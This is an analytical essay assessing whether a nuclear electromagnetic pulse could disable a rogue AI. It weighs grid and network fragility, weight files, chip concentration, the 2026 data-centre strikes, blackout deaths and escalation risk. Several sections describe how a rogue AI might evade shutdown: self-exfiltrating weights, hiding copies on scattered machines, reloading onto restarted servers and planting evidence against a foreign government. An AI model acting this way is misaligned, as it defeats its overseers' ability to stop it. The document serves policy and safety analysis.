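The long-distance links between data centres are mostly optical fibre, which carries light and picks up no current from the pulse. But the light fades with distance, so land routes have amplifiers roughly every 80 kilometres, usually in small buildings with their own power supply. Routers at the ends and junctions direct the traffic. The amplifiers and routers all need electricity, and the pulse could damage them in the same ways it could damage a server.

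A long route needs every one of its amplifiers. On a 1,000-kilometre route with 12 amplifier sites, if each site had a 95% chance of working, the chance that the whole route worked would be

0.95¹² = 0.54, or about 54%.

Internet traffic can usually take other routes, so one broken route doesn't necessarily cut off a data centre. Still, the calculation shows why a small failure rate among rural huts could matter more than the fibre's own immunity to the pulse.

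Undersea cables have an extra weakness. Their seabed amplifiers are too remote for batteries or local power, so landing stations on shore power them through a metal conductor inside the cable. E3 could drive an unwanted current through that conductor, as it did through long lines in 1962. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (Abdu Jyothi, 2023) lists solar storms, which resemble E3, as a threat to long-haul cables. A cable also stops working if a landing station runs out of fuel, unless the station at the other end can power the whole length.

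The EMP Commission concluded that a pulse would disrupt or damage a significant fraction of the electronics in telephone and data networks in the exposed area. It expected mobile networks to do worse than landlines because their equipment was easier to damage and had less backup power. In one simulation of the eastern United States, only about 4% of calls in the worst-hit area went through at first. Outside the exposed area, only 73% went through, because callers kept redialling people inside it whom they could not reach. Service took about ten days to return to normal.

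That simulation is a poor guide to an AI's links, which could do better or worse. It measured telephone calls, and traffic between data centres could do much better than those calls if the core of the network survives, as the Commission assumed. But the ten-day figure depends on there being no long power cut. The Commission thought that networks could handle a short blackout, such as the one in 2003, but that an outage of weeks would probably shut down major telecommunications sites.

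Abdu Jyothi looked at how far a grid failure could spread through the internet by comparing the location of internet equipment with a map of 43 large grids. Each grid can fail as a unit because its generators run in step. Nearly 65% of the equipment sits in fewer than ten of these grids. Amazon's cloud service had 87 "availability zones", which it keeps separate so that one failure won't take down the others. Abdu Jyothi treated zones on the same grid as dependent on each other, which left only 19 independent zones. Moving a service's work to another zone may therefore not keep it running if both zones are on the same grid.

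The largest losses came from a failure of the continental European grid or the Eastern Interconnection in North America. Abdu Jyothi's data include the location of equipment but not the amount of fuel stored next to it, so the results fit the period after backup power runs out better than the first hours of a blackout. They also assume that a whole grid fails, which EPRI thought E1 alone was unlikely to cause immediately in an American interconnection. But the concern gets some support from the blackout that hit nearly all of Brazil in August 2023, when internet outages were widespread.

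### An illustration: two sites in a two-week blackout

In this hypothetical example, two data centres in the same region each use 100 megawatts, and the grid stays off for 14 days. The first has enough diesel to run at full power for two days. The second has a gas plant that can run without the grid and a battery to steady its output. Unless otherwise stated in the table, the backup equipment works, the gas supply continues and nobody delivers more diesel.

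| What happens | Site with two days of diesel | Site with its own gas supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else goes wrong | Runs for 2 days | Runs for all 14 days |
| Both sites cut their power use to a quarter | Runs for about 8 days | Runs for all 14 days |
| Tankers bring half a day's diesel every day | Runs at full power for 4 days, then at half power | Runs for all 14 days |
| Gas pressure fails after 5 days | Runs for 2 days | Runs for 5 days |
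| The pulse disables the generator controls at both sites, and repairs take 3 days | Runs for 2 days, starting on day 4 | Runs for 11 days, starting on day 4 |

The gas site does better in every row, but its advantage depends on a pipeline and controls that the pulse might also affect. The diesel site can still run for two days in total after a delay, because an idle generator burns no fuel.

Suppose the amplifier sites and routers around both data centres have three days of backup power and nobody refuels them. In the first row, the diesel site stays connected for as long as it runs. The gas site loses its connection after day 3 and runs without one for the next 11 days, unless it has a satellite or radio link. An AI cut off there could keep computing but could not direct anything outside the building. It would regain contact once someone refuelled the network sites or restored the grid.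 Until then, anyone who wanted to switch it off would have to go there in person.

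## Whether an AI would survive the loss of many machines

Both data centres in that example could resume work once the grid returned, so an AI running there would lose at most two weeks of computing. Premise 3 requires a greater loss, in which the AI loses enough of its computing base, for long enough, to end the threat or let people end it. Whether that is plausible depends first on what a supporter of the pulse means by "disable".

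### Four meanings of "disable"

| Outcome | What it requires | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy destroyed | No stored file of the AI survives anywhere, even on an unplugged drive | Only training the AI again |
| Running copies stopped | No machine is running the AI, though files of it survive | One suitable set of working servers, and someone or something to start the AI on them |
| Capability reduced | The AI runs on far fewer chips than before | More chips, or power for the ones that stopped |
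| Time gained | The AI stops or slows down for a limited period | The end of that period, unless people have used it well |

Vermeer describes the aim of a pulse as eradicating the AI or severely limiting its capability. These are the first and third outcomes, and they are very different. An AI may still be dangerous after losing most of its chips, and it can be restored even after losing all of them if a single file survives.

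Any of the other three outcomes would also be enough for Premise 3 if people could then eradicate the AI. But they would still have to find the surviving copies, and Vermeer raises this problem with his other big option, shutting down the internet. That would contain the AI without eradicating it, so people would need a separate way to eradicate it and would have to coordinate the work without the internet. They would face much the same problem after a pulse, and would also have less electricity.

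### Why the files outlast the machines

Training an AI produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to input. Chips run the AI by doing arithmetic with those numbers. If the chips lose power, the arithmetic stops, but the file of weights stays on the drive. Another set of chips can load the same file and run a copy that is just as good as the old one.

Developers rarely publish the size of their biggest models, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

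People sometimes imagine that a pulse would wipe magnetic discs. The magnetic part of the pulse is much too weak for that. In a radio-like wave, the magnetic field is the electric field divided by the speed of light, so at the benchmark peak it is

50,000 ÷ 300,000,000 = 0.00017 tesla.

The pulse's magnetic field would be a few times as strong as the Earth's, but roughly 30 times weaker than a fridge magnet's. The danger to a drive comes from surges through its cables, which could burn out its electronics or, in a solid-state drive, the memory chips. An unplugged drive has no cables attached, so it would probably survive.

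The arithmetic of destroying every copy is also discouraging. Suppose a pulse had a 90% chance of destroying each stored copy, which is far more than the evidence on chips supports, and that 20 copies existed. If their fates were independent, the chance of destroying all 20 would be

0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12%.

Copies in the same building would tend to survive or fail together, which makes it somewhat more likely that a pulse would disable all of them. A copy on a continent that the pulse did not reach would still survive.

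A rogue AI might also lose any records it had built up of its plans, its contacts and the systems it had access to. These would be stored separately from the weights and would change every day. A surviving copy with old records, or none, would have to redo much of its work, which would delay the AI but not stop it.

A stopped AI can't restart itself either. A person, another running copy, or a machine set to load it when the power returns has to restart it. If a pulse stopped every running copy in the world at once, the stored files would be inert until a person or one of those machines loaded them. That is the most favourable version of the second outcome, and it would give people a chance to reach the machines first. But many servers restart their software automatically, because their owners want the service back as soon as possible.

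### Why scale depends on scarce chips

Storing an AI is cheap, while running it on a large scale is not. To run the imaginary trillion-weight model at a useful speed, a set of chips has to hold the whole file in its own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of it, so the model needs

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5,

which means at least 13 chips. Servers of this type usually hold eight, so one copy takes two servers. An AI that wanted to do the work of a large organisation would need many thousands of these chips, together with the electricity and cooling for them.

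Few companies own such chips in large numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing from a few cloud providers, and Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, less than any of the biggest American owners.

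The supply of new chips is even narrower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a pulse destroyed large numbers of accelerators, replacing them could take years, and an AI could not easily get around the shortage. But the laboratory evidence that a pulse would halt modern servers is stronger than the evidence that it would break their processors, and chips that have only stopped can be used again as soon as power returns.

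A pulse hits an area regardless of who owns the machines in it, so the location of the chips matters more here than their ownership, though the figures on location are poorer. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that about 75% of AI computing power was in the United States and about 10% in China. This estimate is second-hand and out of date, but if it is even roughly right, an American pulse aimed at AI computing in general would have to strike mainly the United States.

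A lot of computing also lies outside the biggest fleets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If every chip belonging to the five largest owners stopped, the remaining 29% would be about two to three times what OpenAI was using. Many different organisations own that remainder, so a single AI is unlikely to get hold of all of it, but it would not need all of it to survive.

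The biggest sites are also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over the 22 months to June 2026, that is an increase of about

2^(22/7) ≈ 9 times.

A site that would have been the world's largest in 2024 is now about a ninth the size of the largest, but it can still run any AI it could run then. An existing AI can keep running without any of the few largest sites, although training a much stronger successor may require one.

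A pulse is therefore most likely to produce the third outcome, which may harm the AI less than it sounds. Suppose a rogue AI ran on a million chips and lost 99% of them. The remaining 10,000 could run 625 copies of the trillion-weight model at two servers each, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. That loss would probably end any plan that needed a million chips, but it would do much less to stop a plan that 625 copies could carry out.

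### How copies might spread

All this assumes that the AI has copies in more than one place. Large models already do, since the companies that sell them routinely run them in several data centres. But the developer or its cloud provider controls the machines those copies run on, and a rogue AI would need machines that nobody was willing or able to switch off.

Vermeer refers to scenarios in which an AI copies itself over the internet to computers around the world and coordinates the copies. One source he cites for this is a November 2024 threat model from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

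Since then, AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers and at working for long periods without supervision, so it is easier to imagine an AI copying its own weights to an outside machine than it was in 2024. After copying itself, the AI would still need enough suitable chips, a way to keep using them without the owner noticing, and a way to replace the machines it lost. It would also have to keep pursuing its own aims while companies and governments tried to remove it. Progress at hacking helps with some of this, but it doesn't show that an AI could keep a large number of copies running for months.

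An AI that spreads copies of itself across many machines faces a trade-off between computing power and concealment. The most capable hardware is in large data centres owned by well-known companies, whose staff monitor how customers use the machines. Smaller computers are harder to track, but most are too weak to run a large model well. They also tend to sit in less protected buildings, so a pulse might do proportionately more harm to copies hiding on them than to copies in the data centres.

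A pulse that broke network links would also separate the surviving copies from one another. Each could keep running alone, but they could not divide up work or share what they had learned until the links were restored. An AI that relied on coordinating thousands of copies would be substantially less capable, even if most of the machines still worked.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Two wars in 2026 provided evidence of what happens when a company suddenly loses several large data centres. In the first, in the Persian Gulf, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings, cut power and, in some cases, led to water damage from putting out fires (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

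In Bahrain, a second Amazon availability zone failed in April, and the whole cloud region went offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon gave up on recovering part of the data on 15 September. It could not restore anything that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. The damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and exceeded what the design could withstand. But most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

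In the second case, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within a few days in October. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes two sites as shut down and a third as having several modules out of service. Mail, payment and taxi services and other companies' websites failed across Russia, and people in neighbouring countries could not order taxis or food. Some services began to return within days. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) lists search, maps and mail among those coming back by 12 October, though payments took longer.

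According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Yandex permanently lost only 2.84% of the data its cloud customers had stored. The lost data might come to 100,000 terabytes, which is enough space for 100,000 copies of the trillion-weight model. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, so a single backup would have been enough to save any of the lost data.

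The AI hardware is more instructive, because outside specialists seem to have badly overestimated the damage to it. Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, and two of them were in the first data centre that the drones hit. In mid-October, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that computing specialists thought all three had probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke, and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex announced that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has an interest in sounding resilient, and it said only that it was setting the machines up, not that they were running.

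Some cybersecurity experts said that traffic from Russian bots fell to 49% of its usual level after the strikes, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that others soon disputed that there had been a decline. If observers with a working internet could not agree on whether ordinary bots had become less active, officials in a blackout would have great difficulty judging whether a rogue AI was less active.

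### What carries over to a pulse

The clearest lesson from both wars that applies to a pulse is that survival depended on whether the owner had another copy somewhere else. For owners who did, the amount of damage at the site made little difference. A rogue AI that had spread would be in the same position.

The Bahrain case is more encouraging for the proposal. Redundancy works only up to the number of failures its designers expected, and a pulse would strike every zone in a region at once. An AI whose copies were all in one region might lose the use of all of them together, even if they were spread among its zones. Yandex has drawn a similar conclusion about its own services. It is spreading its cloud computing over new, independent locations and has turned on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

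These rebuilding times are also a partial guide to recovery after a pulse. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Emirates, and for Bahrain it promised only a further update in early 2027. Experts thought that Yandex would need about six months to replace its damaged equipment. But fire and water had damaged these buildings, whereas a pulse would leave a building standing. If the servers had only crashed, staff could restart them within hours of the power returning.

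Drones and pulses differ even more in their effect on stored files. Fire and water destroyed drives in the Gulf and in Russia, whereas a pulse would probably leave most drives readable. A pulse would therefore be worse than a drone at achieving the first of the four outcomes, though much better at stopping many machines at once.

Outside the damaged sites, life in Russia and the Gulf went on well enough for the companies to recover. Engineers could drive to work and telephone suppliers, and lorries could carry a supercomputer to another city. A pulse would disrupt life for everyone in the region at once, which would slow both an AI that relied on people to repair its machines and the people trying to find and remove it.

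After the drone strikes, the data centres' owners and customers all wanted them running again. They would want the same after a pulse, because hospitals, banks and water companies rely on the same cloud services. But after a pulse, any site that engineers restored for those customers could also restore the AI, unless the engineers had a reliable way to check that no copy remained on it. Each extra day offline would hurt the people waiting for the machines, so the pulse would gain less time than the machines could physically be kept off.

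### How much ground a pulse would cover

An AI running on machines around the world would also be more likely to survive because a pulse produces strong fields in only a small part of the area it reaches. In what Vermeer calls an extreme notional example, exposing a tenth of the world's land to strong fields would take about 150 nuclear explosions.

Vermeer offers the number to show the scale of the problem, not as a forecast, but it is still hard to reconcile with premise 3. Even after 150 explosions, nine-tenths of the world's land would have escaped the strong fields, and the AI would need only one adequate group of machines there to survive. Vermeer notes that fewer explosions would be needed if weaker fields could disable the electronics, but nobody knows whether they could.

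A supporter could correctly reply that data centres are not spread evenly over the land, and the figures on the concentration of chips make this a serious reply. But it applies to an AI that depends on particular places, rather than one that might be anywhere.

### An AI confined to a few known sites

Such an AI could be very vulnerable. It might be too large to run well outside the biggest data centres, or its plans might need more chips than any smaller site could supply. If it had not yet copied its weights elsewhere, the loss of a few buildings might destroy every copy. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. Those weaknesses would also apply to a rogue AI's data centres.

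Premise 3 is most plausible in this case, but premise 5 is least plausible. Authorities who know which sites matter could try cutting power to them instead of using an electromagnetic pulse. The sites would often belong to one of five companies, which probably have most of their computing in the United States. If the owner refused or had lost control of the site, a state could use drones, which Iran and Ukraine have shown can disable large data centres. Vermeer leaves out physical strikes because they would be difficult to extend to the whole globe, but that reason does not apply to an AI in three buildings.

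The harder case is an AI with most of its capacity at a few known sites and an unknown number of copies elsewhere. Narrower measures could deal with the known sites, so a pulse would be worth considering only for the other copies. Some of those might be running on ordinary office computers, which a pulse has a fair chance of damaging if they are in the region it affects. Others might be files on unplugged drives. Officials could count the machines that stopped, but they would have no list of copies to check them against.

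## What it would cost people, and the risk of nuclear war

Officials would find it much easier to see what the pulse had done to people. Premise 4 is that people would lose less than the AI and that no nuclear war would follow. The pulse passes through the human body without injuring it, so nearly all the harm would come from losing electricity and the services that run on it. The evidence on the grid is consistent with blackouts lasting from hours to many months, and the harm to people would rise steeply the longer they lasted.

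### How a long blackout spreads

The EMP Commission described American infrastructure as "a system of systems" because each service depends on several others. Water is the most urgent of these services. Electric pumps fill the tanks that keep pressure in the pipes, so taps work for a while after the power fails and then run dry. Toilets and fire hydrants stop working too, and sewage works may release untreated waste. In the August 2003 blackout, Cleveland's pumping stations lost power and much of the city lost water within hours.

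The Commission noted that a person can die after three or four days without water, and that shops usually stock enough drinks for one to three days of normal demand. It expected people to turn to rivers and ponds, which are often contaminated. Boiling the water would make it safer, but many homes would have no way to boil it.

Food would run out more slowly. Supermarkets hold one to three days' supply, and regional warehouses hold enough for about a month. People could go hungry while there was still plenty of food a few hours' drive away, because moving it takes lorries, fuel, drivers and some way of knowing which shops need what. Frozen food would spoil in the meantime.

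Fuel would be hard to get even where the tanks are full, because filling stations use electric pumps. Hospitals have generators but would compete for diesel with waterworks, telephone companies and data centres. Patients at home who rely on oxygen machines, dialysis or refrigerated insulin would be in danger sooner. Card payments need power and a network connection at both the shop and the bank. The Commission warned that if electronic payments failed for long, people might have to barter, since there would not be enough cash to replace them.

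Many of these failures would also delay repairs to the grid. Engineers need telephones to coordinate a restart, fuel to reach the substations, and food and water for their families. A two-week blackout could therefore do far more than seven times the damage of a two-day one.

Real blackouts give some idea of the death toll. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City. In 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid, and some customers waited nearly a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, about 0.09% of the population. The storm caused some of those deaths directly, but Puerto Rico also had outside help, including ships, generators and repair crews. Victims of a pulse would get such help only if most of the surrounding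 area still had power.

### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

Discussions of the pulse often cite a much higher figure. Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the EMP Commission, told Congress in *Electromagnetic Pulse: Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2014) that a nuclear pulse or a severe solar storm "could kill 9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". Other versions of the claim add that these deaths would happen within a year.

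The figure goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which most Americans die in the year after a pulse, and asked William Graham, the Commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the right range. He reasoned that, without its infrastructure, the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, in a basically rural economy.

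The 90% figure is a rough estimate, which Graham based on how many people the land could feed and not on a model of a blackout. It depends heavily on which historical period is used for comparison. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, which matches his figure, but it had about 76 million in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity. Using 1900 instead would leave a quarter of the 2008 population alive. Americans in 1900 also had working horses, coal stoves and farming skills that most people now lack, so the number of survivors could be lower than either comparison suggests.

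EPRI's study did not estimate deaths, but it found no support for the blackout that the figure depends on, a nationwide loss of power lasting months or years. Pry assumed that such a blackout would happen and that communications, transport, food and water would collapse with it. EPRI modelled only one burst and only the transmission system. One can agree with both, and think that a year without power would kill a large share of Americans but that a single pulse would not cause such an outage.

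That combination does little to support using a pulse against an AI. EPRI's reassurance covers a single burst over one country, whereas stopping an AI that has spread around the world would take a much larger attack. A blackout on several continents would leave few places able to send food, transformers or engineers to the others. Countries with little stored food and few generators would probably suffer most, although they might contain hardly any of the AI's chips.

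### The comparison of losses

Vermeer gives a test for the first half of premise 4. People would have to know that the attack would weaken the AI's ability to threaten them more than it would weaken their own ability to respond to what the AI did next. Suppose a rogue AI runs at many data centres in one region. One has good shielding and its own gas supply, and the AI has backup copies on another continent. Investigators at AI companies and government agencies are tracing the copies when a pulse strikes the region.

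| Time after the pulse | The AI | The people trying to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Four-fifths of its servers in the region stop. The shielded site and the copies abroad keep running | Telephones and networks fail or clog. Investigators lose track of the copies they were tracing |
| Third day | The shielded site still has gas. The copies abroad are out of contact with it but can act alone | Hospitals and waterworks need the diesel. Many engineers are looking after their families |
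| Second week | Owners restart undamaged servers for their customers, and the AI reloads itself onto some of them | Much of the region still has no power, and few specialists are available to check the restarted servers |

If the AI and the investigators were evenly matched before the pulse, and the AI kept a fifth of its capacity while the investigators kept a twentieth of theirs, the AI would then be four times as strong as they are. The pulse would fail Vermeer's test even though it stopped 80% of the machines it reached.

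The result would be different if the AI had no protected site and no copies elsewhere, and the investigators had shielded equipment and their own power. Armed forces have some equipment built to survive a pulse. But most people who understand large AI models work in ordinary offices at private companies, and the staff who would have to find and disconnect the machines work for cloud providers and utilities.

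Vermeer's test also leaves something out, because it compares people's ability to respond with the AI's ability to threaten them and does not count the people who die in the blackout. A pulse could pass while killing millions. A second comparison is therefore necessary, between the number of people likely to survive with the pulse and without it. Let s₀ be the chance that the affected population survives the AI if nobody uses a pulse, s₁ the chance that it survives the AI and any nuclear war if somebody does, and d the share of people the blackout kills. The pulse saves lives on average only if

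s₁ × (1 − d) > s₀.

If the 90% claim were true, d would be 0.9. Even a pulse certain to defeat the AI without causing a war would leave only a tenth of people alive, so it would be worth using only if the chance of surviving without it was below 10%. If the blackout killed 1%, such a pulse could be worth using against a much smaller threat. But the evidence on premises 1 to 3 suggests that s₁ would be far below 1.

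A person who cared most about avoiding human extinction might accept the pulse more readily than someone using this formula, since even a tenth of humanity could eventually rebuild. But that argument holds only if the pulse improves humanity's chance of avoiding extinction, and a nuclear war could reduce that chance.

### Why a launch would look like an attack

Early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, but not why a government launched it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so leaders on the other side would have only minutes to decide what the launch meant. Military planners have long expected that a nuclear war might begin with a high-altitude explosion to disrupt radar and communications. A government facing such an explosion might fear that it was about to lose its ability to strike back, and feel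 pressure to strike immediately.

For this reason, Vermeer writes that without international communication and a credible signal of intent, the action would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". He thinks it might provoke even partner countries. Whatever the motive, a country whose grid had collapsed would have suffered a nuclear attack on its infrastructure.

Advance warning does not always reach the people who need it. In 1995, Norway told Russia it planned to launch a rocket to study the northern lights, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Some accounts say the officers feared an explosion meant to blind their radar before a larger attack.

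Relations between nuclear powers are now worse than they were then. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It describes three nuclear "peers" that are putting more into deterrence than cooperation. Any warning would therefore have to convince at least two suspicious governments within minutes.

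A message alone would do little to reassure the other government, because a state planning a real first strike would have good reason to send the same one. It would be more convincing if the other government had already seen evidence of the rogue AI on its own networks and had agreed beforehand on what kind of emergency could justify a pulse. A joint decision would be better still, but Vermeer considered the pulse partly because the United States could use it alone and quickly, and reaching an agreement would reduce that advantage. Governments that trusted one another enough to agree on a nuclear explosion might also be able to switch off their own data centres together.

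### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still refers to artificial intelligence. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

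Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel, said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement could reduce the danger of a machine ordering retaliation, but a frightened person could still order it.

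EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not establish who would staff the channel, which incidents required a report or what either side should do after receiving one. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical event for an attack. The published summaries do not mention nuclear measures against an AI.

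One model for the channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres keep a line open around the clock, so a message does not have to wait while someone finds the right official. Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?* (2026) suggests following that model while avoiding its limitations.

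China has often been slow to answer in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. When an American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours before answering the American ambassador. But a Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline describes a scenario in which an AI begins to behave strangely and the two countries have perhaps only minutes to work together.

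Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told Fortune (2023) that the problem was a basic disagreement between the United States and China about what military hotlines are for, rather than the equipment. Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. A call to say that a nuclear explosion was imminent but not hostile would fit that suspicion. If the hotline helps against a rogue AI, it will more likely be by letting the two countries share evidence early and coordinate ordinary shutdowns.

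### What two treaties forbid

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear test explosions "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so a country could not exempt a pulse simply by denying that it was a test. But the American government has long held that the treaty does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. It is unclear whether an operation against a rogue AI would count as war, especially if the weapon exploded over countries that had done nothing wrong. China and France never joined the treaty. Members may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, but they must give three months' notice.

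The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space, including in orbit and on the Moon or other celestial bodies. It does not expressly forbid a nuclear-armed missile from passing through space. However, it requires countries to consult before any activity in space that could cause harmful interference with other countries' activities there. A high-altitude nuclear explosion would very likely qualify, given the damage to satellites in 1962.

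Neither treaty could physically prevent a launch, and a government that expected extinction might ignore both. But other governments would find its explanation for the launch less believable if it was breaking its own promises about nuclear explosions.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has simulated a crisis of this kind in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, with participants playing the most senior American security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, describes four runs of the exercise. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those officials took part in the same run. The other participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

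In the first half, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the United States. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world, for unknown reasons.

During the first half, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

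| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act forcefully to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

These responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. The exercise shows how much would depend on identifying the culprit correctly, but not how hard that would be in a real case, because the designers deliberately withheld the culprit's identity. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

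In the second half, participants looked for ways to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, though Smith and colleagues do not specify whether anyone meant nuclear ones. By then, participants knew from the scenario that an AI was responsible. A real president would not know this for certain. A capable AI might plant evidence against a foreign government, or a foreign government might disguise its own attack as the work of a rogue AI.

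The participants also said that to respond they would need secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, experts who could analyse the AI quickly, and a way to contact China privately. A pulse could damage nearly all of these, including the telephone lines they would need to explain the pulse.

### Being wrong about something irreversible

The participants identified some measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. If officials isolated the wrong data centre, they could reconnect it the next day, apologise and pay compensation. But if they blamed an AI for a Chinese cyberattack and set off a pulse, they would start a nuclear conflict with a country that was already attacking them. If the real cause was a severe software failure,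 the pulse would be a far worse disaster than the failure.

Being 90% sure would therefore be enough for some measures but not for others, because one decision in ten would still be a mistake. A government might accept a one-in-ten chance of an unnecessary shutdown, but the same chance of using nuclear weapons for no reason is a much more serious risk.

A supporter could object that waiting is irreversible too. If the AI is copying itself every hour, a government that waits for certainty may lose its only chance to stop it. This is a good reason to act early, but it favours measures that officials can take on weak evidence and reverse if they are wrong. In the exercise, the answer arrived after a week. A team that had spent that week isolating suspect data centres could still have changed its mind. If it had set off a pulse instead, the grid would already have been down, and the answer might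 not have reached the team.

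## Whether the option is a credible last resort or distorts planning

Premise 5 is that no less destructive measure would work as well as a pulse. It is false if, for example, isolating suspect data centres would work as well. A pulse would probably leave a widespread AI running somewhere, so even quite a poor alternative could match it.

Whether a pulse would work also matters to people planning years ahead. A government can try one in desperation without believing it will work, but a government that counts on one as a backstop must believe it will, and may accept other risks because of that belief.

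### Five conditions for a backstop

The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is a good example of a credible backstop. Operators know what it does to the chain reaction, they test it, and it stops one reactor within seconds. Nobody has to wake a president first. A backstop against a rogue AI would deserve similar trust if it met five conditions:

1. Known effect: there is good evidence of what it would do to the AI.
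2. Rehearsal: the people responsible can practise it and find out what goes wrong.
3. Selectivity: it harms the AI much more than it harms everyone else.
4. Speed: it takes effect before the AI can get out of reach, counting the time people need to decide.
5. Authorisation: somebody has the power to order it and would be willing to.

A measure that fails one or two of these conditions may still be worth trying, but the conditions affect one another. A leader will hesitate to order a measure whose effect is unknown, and without a rehearsal nobody knows how long the measure takes to carry out.

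### How HEMP measures up

A pulse would probably black out a region for at least some hours, but its effect on servers in well-built data centres is uncertain, and nobody could predict how many copies of the AI would survive. Officials could practise making the decision and calling other governments, and engineers could test single machines, but nobody could rehearse the full operation without carrying out an attack. The option's greatest weakness is its lack of selectivity, because a pulse would hit every hospital in the region whether or not the AI had a copy nearby.

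The weapon acts quickly, but deciding to use it could take much longer. A government would first have to establish that an AI was responsible and then convince other nuclear powers that it wasn't attacking them.

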